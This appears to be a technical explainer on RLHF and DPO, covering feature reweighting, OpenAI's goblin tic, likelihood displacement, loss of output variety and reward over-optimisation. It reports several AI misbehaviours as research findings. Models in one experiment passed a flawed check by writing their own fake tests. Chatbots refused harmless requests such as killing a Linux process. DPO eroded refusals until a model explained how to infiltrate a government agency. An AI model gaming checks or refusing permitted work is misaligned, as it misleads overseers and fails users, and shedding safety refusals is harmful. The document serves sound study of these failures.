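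Take any feature of an answer, such as opening with a compliment, and score it 1 if present and 0 if absent. Call exp(reward/β) the answer's weight. Under the reweighting formula, the new rate of the feature is the old model's average of (feature × weight) divided by its average weight. Subtracting the old rate gives:

change in the feature's rate = Cov(feature, weight) / average weight

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages, with all averages taken over the old model's answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to have higher weights than answers without it. So training makes a feature more common when the old model's answers with that feature tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than its other answers to the same prompt.

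The effect on a feature that is either present or absent is easiest to see in odds. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers open with a compliment, and their average weight is 1.5 times that of the other answers. The odds of a compliment go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, so the rate rises to 14%. With β = 1, a reward lead of about 0.4 is enough to produce this increase. After five rounds of training, each starting from the previous result and with the same lead, the rate would reach 46%.

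The formula doesn't depend on what the developer meant to reward, or on why the feature is correlated with the reward. Compliments become more common if raters like them, but also if raters don't care about them and the old model tends to open its more careful answers with one. InstructGPT's hedging may have grown this way when raters were only trying to reward humility.

When β is large and training barely moves the model, the rule simplifies, and a feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. When β is smaller and training changes the model more, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose answers with a feature always score 1, while 95% of the answers without it score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Answers with the feature have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and at β = 5 training makes the feature more common. At β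 = 1, the rare high scorers have a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the feature becomes less common, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect the opposite.

The size of the change also depends on how varied the old model's answers are. If nearly all or nearly none of them have the feature, the rate barely changes, because training has little variation to select from.

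Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding rule for Best-of-N, in which each answer's weight is its rank among the old model's answers, as a fraction between 0 and 1, raised to the power N−1. As N grows, only features of the highest-ranked answers count. This rule is exact except when answers tie, whereas the rule for reinforcement learning assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. They developed both rules to explain why training can make models agree with users' mistakes, and their measurements of Best-of-N moved in the direction the theory predicted.

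The rule for reinforcement learning also treats each prompt as a separate problem. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so a feature rewarded on some prompts can also appear on others where it was not rewarded.

### The goblins

ChatGPT's talk of goblins is a well-documented example of the reward changing a model's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company found the cause.

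After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and "gremlin" 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the hidden instructions for one option, "Nerdy", described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

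The instructions asked for playfulness, which could explain some of this. But mentions had been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

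This is very nearly the comparison the covariance rule requires when optimisation is weak. The audit doesn't establish whether the reward responded to the creature words or to a playful style that happened to include them. This hardly matters for predicting the effect of training, because mentions of goblins would become more common in both cases.

The covariance rule doesn't account for what happened without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had applied the reward only when those instructions were present, yet its staff found that creature words increased over the course of training by nearly the same proportion when they were absent, though from a much lower starting level. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

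Reusing the model's answers as training data probably made the problem worse. Developers often fine-tune models on such answers, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers receive higher rewards, some of them contain the tic, the model writes it more often, and fine-tuning on those answers makes it more common still. A KL penalty then gives little protection, because it discourages departures from the reference model, and a reference model fine-tuned on these examples already has the tic.

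OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy was removed. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

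As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users spotted the instruction soon after the model's release, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that their jokes about it seem to have prompted the company's explanation. The instruction didn't undo the training, and OpenAI published a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

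Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A tendency to slightly overstate how certain an answer is could spread in the same way, but no one could find it by searching for a word.

### Can developers keep a habit where they trained it?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", keeping the same system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation) throughout, and then tested the models under other system prompts. The models learned by imitating examples, without any reward, so the experiment can help explain how a habit spreads but not how it begins.

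The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. After training under a playful mentor prompt, it mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under others. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

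Earlier training may explain why the playful mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread beyond a playful personality. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt and then again under a specific one, the average gap between prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the model already mentioned goblins everywhere. But goblin training also made a different habit, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, spread more widely when the researchers later taught it under a specific prompt. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so a habit learned under one personality may have spread more easily.

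The researchers largely stopped the spread by adding a KL penalty on the model's answers under its default prompt while training it under the training prompt. Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training prompt but 4.5% under other prompts.

They also tried this in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a flawed automatic check that a program could pass by supplying its own fake test. With no penalty, accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in about half of its answers. An ordinary KL penalty stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the improvement, leaving accuracy at 40.7%. When they applied the penalty on the default prompt instead, the model cheated in 0.2% of answers and accuracy reached 44.2%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over the ordinary penalty is uncertain.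 Still, where a developer applies the penalty may matter as much as how large it is.

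## What happens to the answers that were rejected?

In the training described so far, a rejected answer affects the language model only indirectly. It helps set the reward model's scores, and the language model then learns from new answers of its own. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model and trains the language model directly on the stored pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and found that it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to write answers during training.

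### From the reweighting formula to a loss

The reweighting formula gives the best model for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to find the reward for which a given model would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

reward = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer is then:

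d = β × [ln(new / reference) for the preferred answer − ln(new / reference) for the rejected answer]

The tenant's three answers can serve as a check. At β = 1, the probability of the careful answer rose from 0.20 to 0.53, a factor of 2.65, and the probability of the blunt one fell from 0.50 to 0.18, a factor of 0.36. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2.0, which is the gap between the two rewards that produced those probabilities.

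DPO puts this gap into the loss that developers use for reward models, ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Each training step then works as it does for a reward model, except that it pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, instead of their scores. The push again shrinks as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

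### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which can widen in more than one way. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.10.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
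| Both answers lose | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

In both of the lower rows, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown eightfold, so the loss is the same. But in the last row the preferred answer has become less likely, and 0.11 of probability has moved to answers nobody judged. If those are rewordings of the careful answer, the tenant is no worse off, but they could include one that tells the tenant to stop paying rent. In reinforcement learning, the model would eventually produce that answer in a batch and the reward model could give it a low score, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such check.

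Several teams had noticed preferred answers becoming less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied it in a very small experiment. They asked three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After fine-tuning the models on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers, such as "No" preferred to "Never".

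The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every case. Sometimes this was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

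### Why "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the token's score depends on how well its list matches the model's current internal state. To see what can go wrong, suppose each list has only two numbers, one for disagreement and one for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the internal state by the difference between their lists, which is (−1, 1). This is the same as the list for "Yes", so the score for "Yes" rises.

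Multiplying each list by this movement changes the score by 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". A model that started at 80% "No", 10% "Never" and 10% "Yes" ends at about 52% "No", 1% "Never" and 48% "Yes". The DPO loss has improved a great deal.

Razin and colleagues proved that a preferred token tends to lose more probability when its list resembles the rejected token's, and that the tokens whose lists are closest to the difference between those two gain the most. In longer answers, the effect also depends on how similar the model's internal states are while it processes the two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related cause. One DPO step on one pair worked as intended, but it also raised the probability of other answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With thousands of pairs, these side effects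 can counteract each other.

### Training to refuse, and getting compliance

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each write two answers to every unsafe request. An automatic judge sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused fairly often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

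DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less, when it should have made them refuse more. Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on requests held back for testing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a case in which Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency before training, but complied afterwards. No rater or judge had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, but training the models to make one refusal less likely had made refusals in general less likely.

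To find the pairs responsible, the researchers built a similarity score called CHES. It sums the model's internal states across all the tokens in each answer, then takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from general preference data, grouped by score. Training on higher-scoring groups lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. An earlier proposal, counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, was almost no help in predicting these changes.

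Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores stopped the collapse and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals dropped again. This remedy discards at least 85% of the pairs, which is expensive if raters produced the comparisons by hand. It may also be unnecessary for much ordinary training. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement there is often harmless.

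Adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the preferred answer takes less work than filtering. It also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. The term is only a partial safeguard, because the total loss can still fall when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the table above, the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.08. If the term has the same weight as the DPO loss, this drop adds 0.22 to the total, but the DPO loss falls by 0.58.

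Later methods change the optimisation itself. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a two-level training procedure, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance. *ACPO* (2026) treats preferred and rejected answers differently in models that handle images and text. The implied reward of the preferred answers rose briefly and then declined under standard DPO, but it held steady with ACPO's constraint, and most of the pressure fell on the rejected answers.

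### Why the range of answers narrows

A rejected answer may be perfectly good. If raters compare two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver, one has to lose.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the river to the weaver, and the reference model uses both equally often. The reward gap is ln 3, so the reweighting formula gives the river odds of 3 to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 3 to 1, which matches the raters. At β = 0.5 they are 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are about 59,000 to 1, so users would practically never see the weaver even though a quarter of raters preferred it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that training of this kind can favour the majority's choice far beyond its support, which matters for opinions as well as metaphors.

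That paper attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving it. The two claims are compatible, because a heavier penalty preserves more variety than a lighter one, but at a small β the formula still turns a modest majority into near-unanimity.

Reward models make the problem worse when they give different scores to answers that people rate about equally, because training then favours one answer over another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

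### Raters' taste for familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in preference data. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had given both answers the same correctness score, and used two large pretrained models to measure how predictable each answer's wording was. Raters tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful.

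Raters' preference for predictable text may partly be sound judgement. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective. Replacing the raters with AI judges wouldn't remove the preference, because the same paper reports that AI judges also favour text they find easy to predict.

Whatever its source, the effect on training is easy to work out. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the reference probability, where α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this into the reweighting formula gives:

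new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose the reference model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without the bias, training doesn't change those shares. With the bias, if α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, so the most common joke's share grows even though it is no funnier than the others. The estimates of α from the rating data, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

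### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

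Unrelated requests make a weak comparison, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs already scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs answering the same request, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. Some excess sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

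The metaphors for time show the same mixture. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label the metaphors, it found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, along with dozens of rarer ideas. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid workers but discarded the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

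These measurements also don't show that preference training is the cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) came closer to identifying the cause. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning remained.

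| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from imitating examples | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before any preference training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Think, whose examples came from only two other AI models, lost the most at that stage. Instruct still had variety left, and DPO removed a good deal of it. The reinforcement learning here mostly used automatic checks, so the table provides little evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences. Raters' taste for familiar text could still be a cause of narrowing, even if it isn't the largest.

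### When is narrowing a loss?

Training should remove some kinds of variety. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers about it. If training cuts the blunt answer to the tenant from 50% of replies to 4%, the replies vary less and tenants are better off.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, to see how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, the loss among correct programs was less than 10% of the loss among all programs, so most of the lost variety was in wrong answers. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on tasks with precise instructions. RL-Zero kept its variety, including wrong answers, and was right 50% to 61% of the time on school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think.

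Losing correct alternatives makes a model harder to improve. Developers often sample many answers and take the most common one, which helps only if the samples differ. On the same mathematics problems, a vote among 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. On questions that invite misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception. *PRISM* (2026) explains that further training also stops improving a model once its samples are all variants of one solution, because rewards then have nothing new to reinforce.

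With stories, higher quality came with less variety. An AI judge preferred the trained Olmo models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of the trained models' stories contained the equivalent of only 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. Someone who asks for one story gets a better one, but a thousand people who ask get much the same story. Raters can't mark this down because they compare only two stories at a time, and variety is a property of the whole set.

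### Getting some variety back

Users can recover some of the lost variety by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability attached to each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Asking for the probabilities may add little, though. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale, jokes requested with probabilities scored 3.01, jokes requested as a plain list scored 2.93, and jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83. The method's lead over a plain list was larger for poems, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities was no better overall than just asking for all the answers at once.

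Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested this by switching off the model's written reasoning, which recovered almost no variety. They didn't try prompting the model for several answers, so their result doesn't rule out gains from doing that.

Developers can also change which answers they reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method, DivPO, that keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting training pairs, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Diverse Preference Learning* splits the KL penalty into two parts, one favouring varied answers and the other favouring closeness to the reference model, so that developers can strengthen the first separately. But more variety isn't always the right correction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse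 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the human or other target text they were meant to match, and that fine-tuning on examples could bring models closer to the target whether they had been too varied or not varied enough.

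## Why does a higher reward stop meaning a better answer?

If a developer keeps training a model against a reward model, the reward usually keeps rising. The answers improve too at first, but then they stop improving and often get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a range of models against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Models that had moved a little wrote better summaries than before. Beyond that point, the further a model moved, the less raters liked its summaries, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

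One post came from a tenant whose landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. An over-optimised model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". The model summarised posts about a roommate, a job search and a gymnastics hobby in nearly the same words, and all eight published samples contain the misspelling "negatively effecting". The researchers noted the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

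This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model scores worse on new examples than on its training examples by the same measure. An over-optimised model earns a high reward even on posts it has never seen, but the metric itself, as Lambert puts it, was never quite right. Both can occur together, because the reward model may have overfitted its comparisons. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer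 carried over to the second, so the language model was exploiting quirks that the two didn't share.

### A stand-in for human judgement

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or "gold". This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either Best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

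One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model's scores aren't perfect either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between raters' choices and what people really want.

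Scores on a single question jump about, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were:

Best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The starting model scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The number a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly further optimisation erodes that gain. The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000.

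### Finding the peak

The slope of the Best-of-N curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

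The selected answers are best at N = 43. At about N = 180,000, they are no better than a single random answer. If a better reward model halved b, the peak gain would double and occur at around N = 180,000.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

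The gold score peaked higher with larger proxy reward models, and b shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a good deal, but going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't. Making the language model larger had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

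DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Why quality stops rising and then falls

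Some of the gap is due to noise. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a reward of 4 then have an average quality of only 2, because selecting for a high reward also selects for lucky errors. In general, the share of the reward that reflects quality is:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

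Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't explain the fall. In the example, quality still rises by half a point for each extra point of reward.

A reward model can also reward features that merely accompany quality, such as length, and training then produces longer answers that contain no more information. Stiennon and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time.

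The third cause is that optimisation can push the language model towards answers unlike any in the comparisons. If those answers run to a few hundred words, length might reliably indicate quality among them but stop doing so at 2,000 words, where the reward model has no examples to correct it. Given a correct summary and a version with the people's roles swapped, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model chose the correct one 97% of the time. Yet given a post's title once or the same title pasted twice, it preferred the double title about 42% of the time. Human summarisers don't paste titles twice, so ordinary comparisons would rarely have taught the model to prefer the single title.

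Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar answers to be the main reason quality falls, though they didn't test the causes separately. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### "Too much RLHF"

In 2023, people complained that several new chatbots had been through "too much RLHF". Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 2. When someone asked it how to kill a Linux process, which means to stop a program, it refused to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python processes.

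This looks like over-optimisation on a misleading feature. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests, a reward model could learn to favour refusals whenever the word appears, and training would then make such refusals common. But Lambert argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate. He says the balance between safety and helpfulness came from the developers' guidelines for their data, and that the instructions given to the deployed chatbot also contributed.

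The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers should have optimised less if the method was at fault, but if the data was, they needed more examples in which a harmless request containing "kill" gets a helpful answer. Lambert reports that changing the data became the accepted remedy and that these refusals have become less prominent. That supports his view but doesn't prove it, because such examples would also help if the method was at fault, by teaching a reward model that the word alone is little evidence of harm.

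### Why a small average error isn't enough

Even a very accurate reward model may not prevent this, as Lukas Fluri and colleagues explain in a post summarising their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. Developers measure a reward model's average error on the kinds of answers in its training data, but optimisation changes which answers the language model gives.

Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be phrased in countless ways, including with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Suppose harmful answers in that style make up one in a million of the training examples, and the reward model wrongly gives them the highest possible score. This mistake adds at most a millionth of the scoring range to the reward model's average error, but a language model trained to maximise the reward could learn to answer in that style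 every time.

More data helps only up to a point. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the training data covers every possible answer, a small enough average error guarantees a good model. But the error must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer, which is extremely small for a language model. If there are enough different harmful styles, no choice of training data is safe by their definition. With 100 styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 1% or less of the data, so a reward model can be completely wrong about that style while its average error stays within 1%.

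A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Under the reweighting formula with β = 0.1, a mistaken reward lead of 1.38 makes an answer as likely as one that was originally a million times likelier. That mistake adds only about 0.0000014 to the average error. Rarer answers need a larger mistake to become common, but that mistake adds even less to the average error.

These worst-case results show that an accurate reward model can have a disastrous flaw, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and call their results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

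### When a KL penalty fails

Whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially as they get bigger, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

Suppose a model raises its average reward by about 10 by giving answers with reward errors above a large number t, 10/t of the time. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the reference model's chance of such an error is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

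| Error above (t) | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the model can gain the same reward with almost no KL divergence by giving a vastly overrated answer once in every 100,000 responses. Its other answers barely change, so the training doesn't help users. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed reward, however large the gain and however small the allowed KL divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof shows that such models exist, but a real training run might not produce one.

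Light-tailed errors are much safer. If they are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving the ideal model.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so heavy tails could still exist.

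Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which is puzzling if errors are usually light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors aren't independent of quality. Suppose a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that it overrates, however strict the selection. If the features it overrates also make answers worse, as the misspelt pleas for help did, quality can fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

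### How far should a developer push?

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping sooner. The gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so at a given divergence the penalty raised the proxy score without any real improvement. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

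The reward will still be rising when quality peaks, so stopping training at the right time requires another measure of quality. A second reward model trained on separate comparisons can help, as in Anthropic's experiment, but it won't detect errors that both models share.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. They model choosing an answer as picking the largest of many draws from a normal distribution. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above it. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so it can't help anyone find anything better than the best of those. The researchers prove that, in this model, the improvement can't exceed:

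σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the model could safely move further. If the term with M is smaller, moving further can't help and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow in step with the term containing M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In Best-of-N, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

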